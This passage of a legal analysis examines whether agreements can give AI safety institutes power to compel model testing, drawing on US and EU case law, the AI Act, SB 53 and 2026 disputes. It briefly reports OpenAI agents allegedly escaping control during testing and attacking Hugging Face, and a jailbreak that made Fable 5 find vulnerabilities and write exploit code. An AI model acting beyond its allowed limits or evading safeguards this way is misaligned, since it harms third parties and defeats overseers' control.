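The European Union has a similar constitutional rule. Under the principle of conferral in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the EU may act only within the powers that its member states have given it in the treaties, and Article 13 applies the same limit to each institution. In 1991 the European Commission signed an agreement with the United States on cooperation in competition cases. France objected, and in 1994 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's act because the treaty gave the power to conclude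 such agreements to the Council, where national ministers sit. The Commission already had wide powers over competition within Europe, and the US government had agreed to cooperate, but neither fact gave the Commission the power to conclude the agreement.

### Why the rule is so strict

A company might reasonably ask why the law should protect it from a power it is happy to accept. A frontier developer has good lawyers and knows the risks of its models better than most legislators do. If it wants CAISI to be able to stop its releases, the rule against creating that power by agreement seems to prevent something useful for the sake of formality.

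Agreement cannot give a public body legal power, mainly because limits on public power protect people who did not sign the agreement. In the United States, the elected legislature decides which kinds of coercion the government may use, how much to spend on them and what safeguards to attach. An agency that could gain new powers by negotiation would bypass those decisions. For example, it might offer a company an easier inspection in exchange for authority that Congress had refused. The company could accept because the deal suited it, even though voters had no say.

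A power to delay a release also affects many people besides the developer. Customers may have planned around the new model, and a competitor may gain from the delay. When a legislature creates such a power, it normally specifies who may use it, on what grounds, and how somebody can appeal. A power created by memorandum would have only the safeguards that two organizations thought to include, and it could differ between developers.

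A developer can give a tester access to its own servers, but it cannot lift the limits on CAISI's authority, because those limits come from Congress. Similarly, a driver cannot give a traffic warden the power to make arrests.

The rule has a drawback while Congress is slow to act. If agreements could create powers, CAISI might already be able to stop a dangerous release. But the companies willing to grant it that power would probably have been the more careful ones, and the others could have refused to sign.

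### Agreeing to a different kind of judge

Some rulings seem to contradict this, because they let people agree to a decision-maker who could not otherwise have decided their case. *Consenting to Adjudication Outside the Article III Courts* (2018) describes two Supreme Court cases that developed this exception. Both concern Article III of the Constitution, which gives federal judges tenure during good behavior and forbids Congress from cutting their pay, so that politicians cannot easily pressure them.

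William Schor, a customer of a commodities broker, filed a complaint against the broker with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a federal agency. The broker said that Schor owed it money on his account. Schor insisted that the agency decide this claim too, although it was a state-law claim that courts usually hear. The agency's judge ruled against him on both his complaint and the broker's claim. Schor then argued that an official without an Article III judge's protections could not decide the broker's claim.

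The Supreme Court rejected Schor's argument in *Commodity Futures Trading Comm'n v. Schor* (1986), but it distinguished two purposes of Article III. The first is to give each litigant an independent judge, a personal right that Schor had waived. The second is to stop Congress from moving the courts' work to bodies that Congress or the President can control more easily. The Court said that a litigant's consent cannot cure a violation of the second kind because these limits serve "institutional interests that the parties cannot be expected to protect," and that consent cannot confer subject-matter jurisdiction for the same reason.

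The Court therefore had to examine the arrangement itself, and it found that the arrangement intruded only slightly on the courts. The agency dealt with one specialized area of law, and it could hear a broker's claim only if the claim arose from the same transaction as the customer's complaint. It needed a district court to enforce its orders, and judges could review its legal rulings without deferring to the agency. Congress had also authorized the agency to hear such claims. Schor and the broker could not have given it jurisdiction by consent alone over a dispute outside that authorization, such as one about the sale of a house.

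In *Wellness International Network v. Sharif* (2015), the Supreme Court extended this reasoning to bankruptcy judges, who serve 14-year terms. Richard Sharif owed a health products company more than $650,000 in legal fees and filed for bankruptcy. The company claimed that assets he described as belonging to a family trust were really his, and a bankruptcy judge agreed. On appeal, Sharif objected that the judge had lacked constitutional authority to give a final judgment on the question. The Court held that a bankruptcy judge may decide such a claim if the parties consent knowingly and voluntarily, even if they show it only by their conduct. It sent the case back for the appeals court to consider whether Sharif had given such consent.

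Here too, the bankruptcy judges' authority came from a statute. Congress had let them give final judgment in certain disputes "with the consent of all the parties," but otherwise they could only propose findings to a district judge. District courts could also take cases back. The Court noted that bankruptcy judges had no "free-floating authority" to decide other claims. Chief Justice John Roberts dissented because he thought the arrangement violated the separation of powers and that the litigants could not consent to such a violation. The justices disagreed about whether consent could satisfy the Constitution, but none of them suggested that it could replace the statute.

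These cases complicate the general rule but are therefore still compatible with it. Legislators can create a power and make a person's consent the condition for using it. For instance, Congress could let CAISI order any developer that had chosen to enter a testing program to continue providing access for thirty days. The developer's choice would trigger the power, but the power would come from Congress. Consent decrees, some arbitration awards and binding commitments to regulators similarly depend on legal authority. No such statute supports CAISI's memoranda.

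### Letting the police in

Consent searches are a closer comparison to model testing, because someone who controls a private place lets officials look around. The Fourth Amendment generally requires police to have a warrant to search a home, but consent is an exception. An officer without a warrant may knock and ask to come in, as a neighbor could, and the owner may refuse.

Police may search without a warrant if the owner agrees. In *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973), the Supreme Court held that consent must be voluntary, judged from all the circumstances, but police need not tell people they may refuse. In *Florida v. Jimeno* (1991), it held that the search may go as far as a reasonable person would have understood the consent to allow, so consent to a search of the kitchen does not cover the bedroom.

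Consent removes the owner's objection, but it does not give the officer a power to search. American courts have generally let people withdraw consent before a search is over, and the officer must then stop unless the law provides another ground for continuing. The officer can still use what he or she has already seen, and it may be enough to persuade a judge to issue a warrant, which would give the officer a power to search that the owner could not cancel.

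In *United States v. Aukai* (2007), by contrast, a federal appeals court upheld a search of an airport passenger who had said he no longer wanted to fly. Daniel Aukai had walked through the metal detector at Honolulu's airport in 2003 and been sent for further screening because he had no identification. Officers searched him despite his change of mind and found drugs. The court reasoned that airport screening does not depend on the passenger's consent, so Aukai could not end it by withdrawing his. A developer working with CAISI is much more like the homeowner than the passenger.

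### A power that comes from a contract

An agreement can give a public body a power in Hohfeld's sense, because contracts routinely create such powers, so the simple version of the rule needs qualifying. For example, a binding contract could give CAISI an option to extend a test by ten days. If CAISI sent notice that it was using the option, the developer would have a new duty to keep the model available.

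But METR could have the same option, because ordinary contract law is what makes the option binding. If the developer ignored the notice, CAISI could not punish it or send officers to its data center. The government would have to sue for breach of contract, as METR would.

The clause imposing $1 million a day would probably fail even in a binding contract. American courts enforce an agreed sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss from a breach, but not if its purpose is to punish. The government might struggle to show that an interrupted test cost it anything close to $1 million a day. English courts are somewhat more willing to enforce such clauses. Since 2015 they have asked whether the sum is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in performance, and public safety is a strong interest. Neither approach lets an agency impose a fine on its own authority.

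A binding promise to delay release would be more valuable. If the developer had promised not to release the model until CAISI finished testing, a court might enforce that promise with an injunction. For that developer, the practical effect could be close to that of regulation. But the contract would not bind a competitor that had refused to sign, or the cloud company that hosts the model, and it would create no new duties after it expired.

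### Accepting access and commanding it

CAISI and UK AISI can do model testing by agreement when it needs only the developer's cooperation, but an agreement cannot empower them to issue orders that override a refusal.

| What the institute wants to do | Is agreement enough? | What else it may need |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model that the developer supplies | Yes | Authority to do this kind of work |
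| Recommend a fix or a later release | Yes | Nothing, but the developer may decline |
| Enforce a promise of thirty days' access | Only if the agreement is binding | A court's help if the developer refuses |
| Order access to continue without such a promise | No | A statutory power |
| Prohibit a release | No | A statutory power, or a court order enforcing a binding promise to wait |
| Fine a developer for refusing a test | No | A statutory power |
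| Demand a closed model from a developer that never agreed | No | A statutory power |

Whether a test requires a legal power depends on the developer's consent, not on how intrusive the test is. A developer could let CAISI examine its weights for a year, and CAISI would still be relying on consent. If the developer then closed CAISI's account, CAISI would need a legal power to order it to have the model answer even one more prompt.

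Suppose that on day ten CAISI's director responds to the cutoff with a formal letter ordering the developer to restore access and hold the release until CAISI has studied the attack on the power grid. The developer has no legal duty to obey, even though it has cooperated for ten days. If it restores access anyway, CAISI can lawfully resume testing because the developer has consented again, but the developer could withdraw that consent the next day. Whether consent is free when the government is asking for it is a separate problem.

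If a public body had no legal power to fine a developer, the developer's payment would not make the fine lawful. In 1992, the House of Lords held that the Woolwich, a building society, was entitled to recover, with interest, tax it had paid under invalid regulations. A developer that paid an unauthorized fine to a British institute would have a good argument for getting its money back with interest too.

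The developer's agreement with CAISI does not reduce the powers of other agencies either. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), a restaurant worker had agreed to arbitrate disputes with his employer. The Supreme Court held that this did not stop the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had not signed the agreement, from using its own statutory authority to sue the employer. Similarly, a memorandum that let the developer end CAISI's testing at any time would not protect it from an agency with a statutory power to investigate. That agency could begin on day eleven, and the developer could not stop it by withdrawing consent.

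## Promises that a statute makes binding

Some agreements have public effect because legislation gives it to them and determines how far it goes. If two companies let a private arbitrator settle their dispute, a court will usually enforce the arbitrator's decision much as it would enforce its own. If a company promises the European Commission that it will stop a suspect business practice, the Commission can later fine it for breaking the promise. Both cases depend on the companies' consent as well as the legislation.

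### Arbitration

Arbitrators get their authority from the parties who appoint them and can decide only the disputes those parties agreed to send them. If a developer and an evaluator put an arbitration clause in their contract, a specialist could decide within a week whether the developer had wrongly ended a test, while a lawsuit would usually take longer.

An arbitrator cannot seize money or jail anyone, so a winner whose opponent refuses to comply needs a court. American courts rarely ordered people to keep a promise to arbitrate until Congress passed the Federal Arbitration Act in 1925. Courts can now order a reluctant party to arbitrate, and can confirm an award, which gives it the force of a judgment. The Act also lets arbitrators summon witnesses who never agreed to the arbitration, which the parties' contract alone could not do.

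Under the Act, a court must confirm an award unless it finds one of a few serious defects, such as fraud, corruption or arbitrators exceeding their powers. A mistake of law is not one of these defects, but Hall Street Associates and its tenant, the toy company Mattel, tried to add it by contract. They disagreed about who should pay to clean up the leased property in Oregon after tests found an industrial chemical in the well water. With the trial judge's approval, they agreed to arbitrate on condition that the judge would overturn any award based on a legal error. The arbitrator decided for Mattel, the judge found such an error, and the arbitrator then decided for Hall Street.

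In *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a contract cannot add to the Federal Arbitration Act's list of grounds for overturning or changing an award. Hall Street argued that because arbitration rests on agreement, courts should respect the terms the parties chose. The majority replied that under the Act, courts "must" confirm an award unless a listed ground applies, with no exception for parties who agree otherwise, and that full legal appeals would destroy the speed that makes arbitration useful. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented because he thought Congress had passed the Act to enforce fairly negotiated agreements like this one.

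*Hall Street Runs Both Ways* (Falk, 2013) describes a federal appeals court decision holding that parties cannot reduce the court's role below the statutory minimum either. But the Supreme Court left open what other laws might allow, and later in 2008 California's highest court let parties agree to review for legal error under the state's arbitration statute. A developer and an evaluator in San Francisco might therefore get the review that Hall Street could not, if they drafted their contract with that statute in mind.

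### Consent decrees

A consent decree is a settlement that a judge adopts as a court order. Breaking an ordinary settlement is a breach of contract, but a party that breaks a consent decree may also be in contempt of court, and the judge can fine it until it complies.

In 1980 the Vanguards, an organization of Black and Hispanic firefighters, sued the city of Cleveland for discriminating in hiring and promotion. The city agreed to a settlement that reserved some promotions for minority firefighters, including people who had not shown that they had personally suffered discrimination. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids courts to order an employer to promote someone it turned down for a reason other than discrimination. The firefighters' union therefore objected that the judge could not approve, even with the consent of the city and the Vanguards, terms that he could not have ordered after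 a trial.

The Supreme Court disagreed in *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986). It held that the prohibition did not cover consent decrees, and that a decree may give broader relief than a trial could have produced, because its obligations come from the parties' agreement. A decree must still resolve a dispute within the court's subject-matter jurisdiction, stay within the general scope of the case, and further the purposes of the law the plaintiffs sued under. It cannot violate that law or impose duties on someone who has not agreed. The union could object, but it could not veto a decree that required nothing of it.

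The parties' agreement therefore had more effect in Cleveland than in Hall Street. Congress had told courts quite precisely what to do with an arbitration award, but it had left employers and employees considerable freedom to settle discrimination claims and had encouraged them to do so.

### Facebook's outside assessor

The FTC's privacy settlements with Facebook show how a consent order can give outsiders a continuing role inside a technology company. The 2012 order required Facebook to have an independent professional assess its privacy program every two years for twenty years. PwC, the accounting firm that did the assessments, reported in 2017 that the privacy controls were operating effectively. A year later, newspapers revealed how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, which Facebook had known about since 2015.

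The 2019 settlement, which a federal judge approved in 2020, gave the assessor a much stronger position. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor. The assessor has to gather facts and run tests independently, without relying mainly on what management says, and Facebook must not mislead the assessor. All of these terms could help an AI evaluator. PwC's experience suggests that an order to admit an assessor achieves little if the assessor depends on the company for evidence.

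Because Facebook consented, the FTC did not have to prove its allegations. The FTC Act gave the agency the power to issue the order, and it also lets courts impose civil penalties on a company that violates a final order.

Even a statutory order must be clear enough to enforce. LabMD, a medical laboratory, fought the FTC's charges instead of settling, and the agency ordered it to maintain a reasonable data security program. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the order because it did not tell LabMD specifically what to do or stop doing. An order to give evaluators "employee-like access," without further detail, could fail for the same reason.

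### Alrosa and commitments in competition law

EU competition law lets a company under investigation offer commitments, which the European Commission can make binding by decision without ruling on whether the company broke the law. If the company later breaks a commitment, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover, still without proving that the original conduct was illegal. In 2013 it fined Microsoft €561 million for failing to show millions of Windows users the choice of web browsers it had promised.

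The leading case on how far such commitments can go involved De Beers, the largest diamond producer, which had agreed to buy about $800 million of rough diamonds a year from its Russian competitor Alrosa. The Commission worried that this strengthened De Beers's hold on the market. The two companies jointly offered to reduce the sales. After other companies in the trade criticized that offer, De Beers offered on its own to stop buying from Alrosa altogether from 2009, and the Commission made that offer binding. Alrosa sued, and a lower court agreed that a complete ban was disproportionate.

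In *Commission v Alrosa* (C-441/07 P, 2010), the Court of Justice reversed that decision. The Commission had to check that the commitments addressed its concerns and that the companies had not offered something less burdensome that would address them equally well. It could accept commitments that went further than what it could have ordered, because a company that offers commitments knowingly accepts that they may do so. The reasoning resembles that of the *Cleveland* case, and here too the power to accept the offer came from legislation, an EU regulation of 2003.

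Alrosa lost its main customer because of another company's promise. The Court has since given outsiders more protection. In 2020 it annulled a Commission decision that bound the film studio Paramount to its promise not to honor certain clauses in its contracts with broadcasters, because the Commission had paid too little attention to the contractual rights of broadcasters such as Canal+.

### Binding commitments under the AI Act

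*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act sets out a similar mechanism. The European Commission may ask a provider, the Act's term for a developer, to take measures ranging from reducing a risk to withdrawing a model from the market. Before doing so, the Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to mitigate that risk at EU level, the Commission may make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Systemic risks are, roughly, those that come from the abilities of the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market or the public.

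The Commission has had this power only since August 2, 2026, so the courts have not yet interpreted it. *Alrosa* suggests that a developer could bind itself to more than the Commission could have demanded, but Article 93(3) covers only commitments to implement "mitigation measures." Testing finds risks but does not by itself reduce them, so a promise only to admit an outside evaluator might not qualify. A promise to install new safeguards and have an outsider check that they work would fit the wording better.

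A developer also seems to risk less by breaking a commitment under the AI Act than under competition law. The Act's list of conduct that the European Commission can fine includes failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, but it does not expressly mention breaking a provider's own commitment. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to reopen closed proceedings if a provider does not respect its binding commitments, if the case was closed on misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. To fine the provider, the Commission would then presumably have to establish a violation that is on the list. It could argue that an accepted commitment counts as a requested measure, so that breaking the commitment is itself a listed violation, but this argument is untested.

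None of this affects the Commission's separate power under Article 92 to evaluate a model without any promise from the provider.

### External evaluators in the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, but it does not require outside evaluators. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) does require them. Independent experts drafted the Code, and companies can choose whether to sign it.

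Under Appendix 3.5 of the safety and security chapter, a signatory must have qualified independent external evaluators test its model for systemic risk, in addition to its own staff. The evaluators must know the relevant field, have experience testing models, have suitable security arrangements and agree to protect confidential information. The signatory must give them adequate access, information and time. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists examples of access, including the model's internal signals, its chains of thought and the versions with the fewest safeguards. The signatory also promises not to store or analyze the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass a particular test.

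The appendix has two exceptions. One lets a signatory do without external evaluators if the model is "similarly safe" to, or safer than, a model that has already met the Code's requirements. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, and the two must have no known differences that would foreseeably increase the risk. A minor update could meet these conditions, but a developer's most capable model yet is unlikely to.

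The other exception applies when a signatory starts looking early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of a suitable search is a public call lasting 20 business days. The signatory must then allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A signatory that uses either exception must justify it in its report to the AI Office.

After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to a corresponding version with minimal safeguards, again unless the model is similarly safe. They promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing users' data. They can normally delay publication of a finding by no more than 30 business days. These protections are close to the safe harbor that American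 researchers have been asking for, and the evaluators also get access that an ordinary account does not provide.

The Code is less specific about how deep the access must be. Charnock and colleagues note that "appropriate" access may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and that the Code does not specify when each is necessary. They suggest that these standards correspond respectively to their own black-box, grey-box and white-box access levels. According to the introduction to the safety chapter, appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. If the researchers' reading is right, evaluators of a much more capable new model should usually get at least grey-box access.

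Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among about two dozen companies that had signed the Code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Signing the Code mostly changes how a company proves that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories can rely on the Code, while other providers must show compliance in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A signatory that skipped external evaluation without a valid exception would not automatically have broken the law, because the legal duty is the one in the Act, but it would have to convince the Commission that it had met that duty by other means. Under the Act, the Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.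 Evaluators have no claim that they could take to court, and a signatory can leave the Code.

### California's penalties for broken frameworks

California can penalize developers for violating safety policies they wrote themselves. *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

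Under SB 53, the framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its mitigations. Whenever the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also summarize the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. The law does not require it to use any evaluators, so it could lawfully report that none were involved. Giving someone a model mainly to evaluate it does not count as deploying it, so a developer can give evaluators early access without having to publish its release report at that point.

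A developer that does not follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. If a framework promised METR thirty days of access to every new model before release, and the developer ended that access on day ten, the developer could owe the state a penalty even if it had no contract with METR. METR could report the violation but could not sue over it under SB 53.

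The developer can also rewrite the framework. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. SB 53 does not require advance notice, so a developer might try to drop the promise and explain why weeks later. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes a similar complaint and adds that a company could lawfully announce that it does essentially nothing about these risks. This is probably true, although such an announcement would make it hard for the company to reassure customers or legislators.

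The legislature considered a stronger bill. Amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from shortly before the final vote.

Penalties for breaking specific promises encourage companies to make vague ones, and OpenAI may have responded to this incentive. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, points out that the company's older Preparedness Framework says OpenAI works with third parties to evaluate models and stress-test safeguards. The separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 for SB 53 and the EU Code, says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input" from external experts, who may include independent evaluators. That statement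 would be difficult to violate. By signing the EU Code, though, OpenAI agreed to much firmer terms in Europe.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer could violate this rule by advertising an independent evaluation that never took place, no matter how vague its framework was.

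The first public dispute over SB 53 came in February 2026, when a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reported the claim and OpenAI's denial. The group had no right to sue OpenAI, so it could only publicize its claim. California adopted two more laws on outside evaluators in September 2026, according to CIO Dive.

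### OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with California

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI seems to be binding despite its title. OpenAI needed to reorganize its business, which a nonprofit controls. California law requires the attorney general to supervise charities and protect their assets, so he could have challenged the reorganization. In October 2025 he agreed not to object, in exchange for a list of promises.

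The memorandum states that its signatories can bind each side. It can end only if both sides agree in writing. Both sides consented to have the San Francisco Superior Court decide disputes about it. That consent matters for personal jurisdiction, but the court's authority to hear such cases comes from California's constitution.

Under the memorandum, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including halting a release. The attorney general may hire experts at OpenAI's expense, but only to review major corporate changes, such as a change of control. The memorandum does not require outside testing of OpenAI's models. Not For Private Gain cites trial testimony that the committee has twice formally asked to delay a release, but it doubts that the committee's part-time board members have enough staff to supervise the company closely.

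### If California and OpenAI settle

California sued OpenAI in the same San Francisco court on November 16, 2026, over an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The state claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. The court has not ruled on any of the allegations.

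Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* says that the state wants an order requiring OpenAI to test and develop its models safely. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) mentions monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Neither article describes a demand for outside evaluators, but the two sides could easily include such a requirement in a settlement. For example, they could agree that before OpenAI releases any new frontier model, an evaluator approved by the attorney general will have thirty days to test the model and inspect OpenAI's testing environment for agents.

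If OpenAI and the state put this promise in a private contract and the state drops its case, OpenAI's duty is contractual. If OpenAI then ended a test on day ten, the state would have to sue again for breach, or ask the original court to enforce the settlement if the parties had arranged for the court to keep that authority.

The state would do better to have the judge enter the terms as a judgment with an injunction. The Unfair Competition Law authorizes injunctions to prevent unfair practices, and an outside check on how OpenAI contains its agents relates closely to what the state says went wrong. A requirement to test OpenAI's models for political bias would be much harder to connect to the case. The judge could reject terms that conflicted with the law or public policy, but would probably have no reason to reject the outside check.

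With the injunction in place, cutting the test short would violate a court order. The evaluator would not be a party to the case, so it would normally have to alert the attorney general, who could ask the judge to hold OpenAI in contempt and order it to restore access. California law also provides a civil penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of such an injunction, and counts each day of a continuing violation separately. Twenty missing days would therefore cost OpenAI at most $120,000 if each day counted as one violation, a negligible amount for the company. Here too, a promise to delay the release until the test was complete would be far more valuable.

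The parties could also agree on a larger payment for each missed day, as parties to federal environmental decrees often do, but the limits on penalty clauses could apply to a settlement as well.

The parties might prefer to name CAISI as the evaluator. The court's order would then legally require OpenAI to admit CAISI's staff. CAISI would still have no power to give OpenAI instructions, and a California judge could not make a federal agency accept the work. If OpenAI locked CAISI's staff out, CAISI could tell the attorney general, as METR could.

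The settlement would also leave every other developer free to refuse. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). To get the same thirty days from Anthropic or Google, California would need their agreement, a separate case against each, or a new law.

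## Pressure: when consent to government testing is not free

CAISI cannot order a developer to hand over a model, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which can restrict exports of American technology. A developer may therefore worry about what the rest of the department could do if it refused CAISI's testers. In June 2026 the department used its export powers against two of Anthropic's models, ten days after President Trump signed an executive order that described government testing as voluntary.

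### Executive Order 14409

Most of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns the government's own defenses against cyberattacks. Section 3, on frontier models, directs officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify for that reason alone.

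Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model they are developing is covered. They can also give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners," and help choose those partners. The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* notes that many news reports missed this, and that the order does not say who can be a trusted partner or how long their early access lasts. Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, adds that the NSA director can designate a model even if its developer never asked.

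An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that Trump called off a signing ceremony in May about three hours before it was due to start. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning, worried that voluntary review could turn into licensing. The draft already contained a clause to prevent this, which survived. Under that clause, nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

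The disclaimer protects developers less than it seems to. It limits only what section 3 authorizes, while section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, including export control. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not sue on the disclaimer if testing became compulsory in practice. In any case, Just Security notes that the order invokes no existing statute that would support a licensing system, and expects courts would have blocked one.

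### The framework the government has not published

Officials had until August 1 to design the framework, and on August 4 they briefed a handful of companies on it. According to Semafor, they told the companies they would not publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework excludes open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art." Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the briefing agreed to the arrangement, but much of the industry still did not know which models it covered. Some companies worried that those left out of the briefing would not volunteer because they knew too little about the terms.

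Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked the Commerce Department for the complete text of the framework on August 7, and the nonprofit filed its lawsuit on September 1. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said in mid-October that the framework was still unpublished. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

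Secrecy keeps outsiders from seeing whether the framework attaches any consequence to refusing. It does not make the companies' agreement involuntary, since those that took part presumably know what they agreed to.

### The June directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and several private organizations helped test Fable 5's safeguards.

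Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The government learned of the researchers' report, and the two sides describe what followed differently. An official told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives Sacks's account, in which Anthropic refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding and said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

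Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main sentence, which required Anthropic to apply for a license before exporting or transferring either model abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

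The restriction also applied to people who might have helped resolve the problem, including Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom would normally have worked on the safeguards. It covered foreign governments too, so AISI, which had tested Fable before the launch, would have needed a license to keep testing it. AISI does not appear to have said publicly whether it was among the foreign testing bodies that reportedly lost access. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* says that many allied governments were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

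Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, he noted that Anthropic had "committed to work with the US government on protocols and standards and releases." The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

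By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. The company maintained that the original finding was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model the company had tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic also promised the government expanded access, before release, to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It promised staff to work alongside the testers as well. Some of this continued earlier work, but the company negotiated the rest while the government was keeping Anthropic's best models off the market.

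### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but two White House offices asked it to begin with a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first request of its kind before a model's release. OpenAI agreed and began the limited launch on June 26, while most of Anthropic's customers were still waiting for Fable.

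Sam Altman called the change "bad news." RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it did not want this kind of process to "become the long-term default" but thought cooperating was the best route to a wider release. The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on July 8, according to a report cited in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI received no public order like the one sent to Anthropic.

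### Whether the directive was lawful

Rozenshtein thinks the legal authority for the directive is at least plausible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical and identifies problems with both provisions Lutnick cited.

The first, section 744.22 of the export regulations, concerns military intelligence uses and users in a short list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick's letter restricted foreigners of all nationalities and did not say which military intelligence use the Commerce Department feared. The department could answer that a spy agency can easily open an account through a company in a friendly country.

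The second provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), four House members from both parties asked whether the department had first gone through the interagency and public notice process described in the same section. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and none was required. The bureau had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license.

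A bigger problem for Commerce is that using a model may not be an export. Someone in Paris who sends Fable a question gets text back, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as releasing a technology. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law may not cover it.

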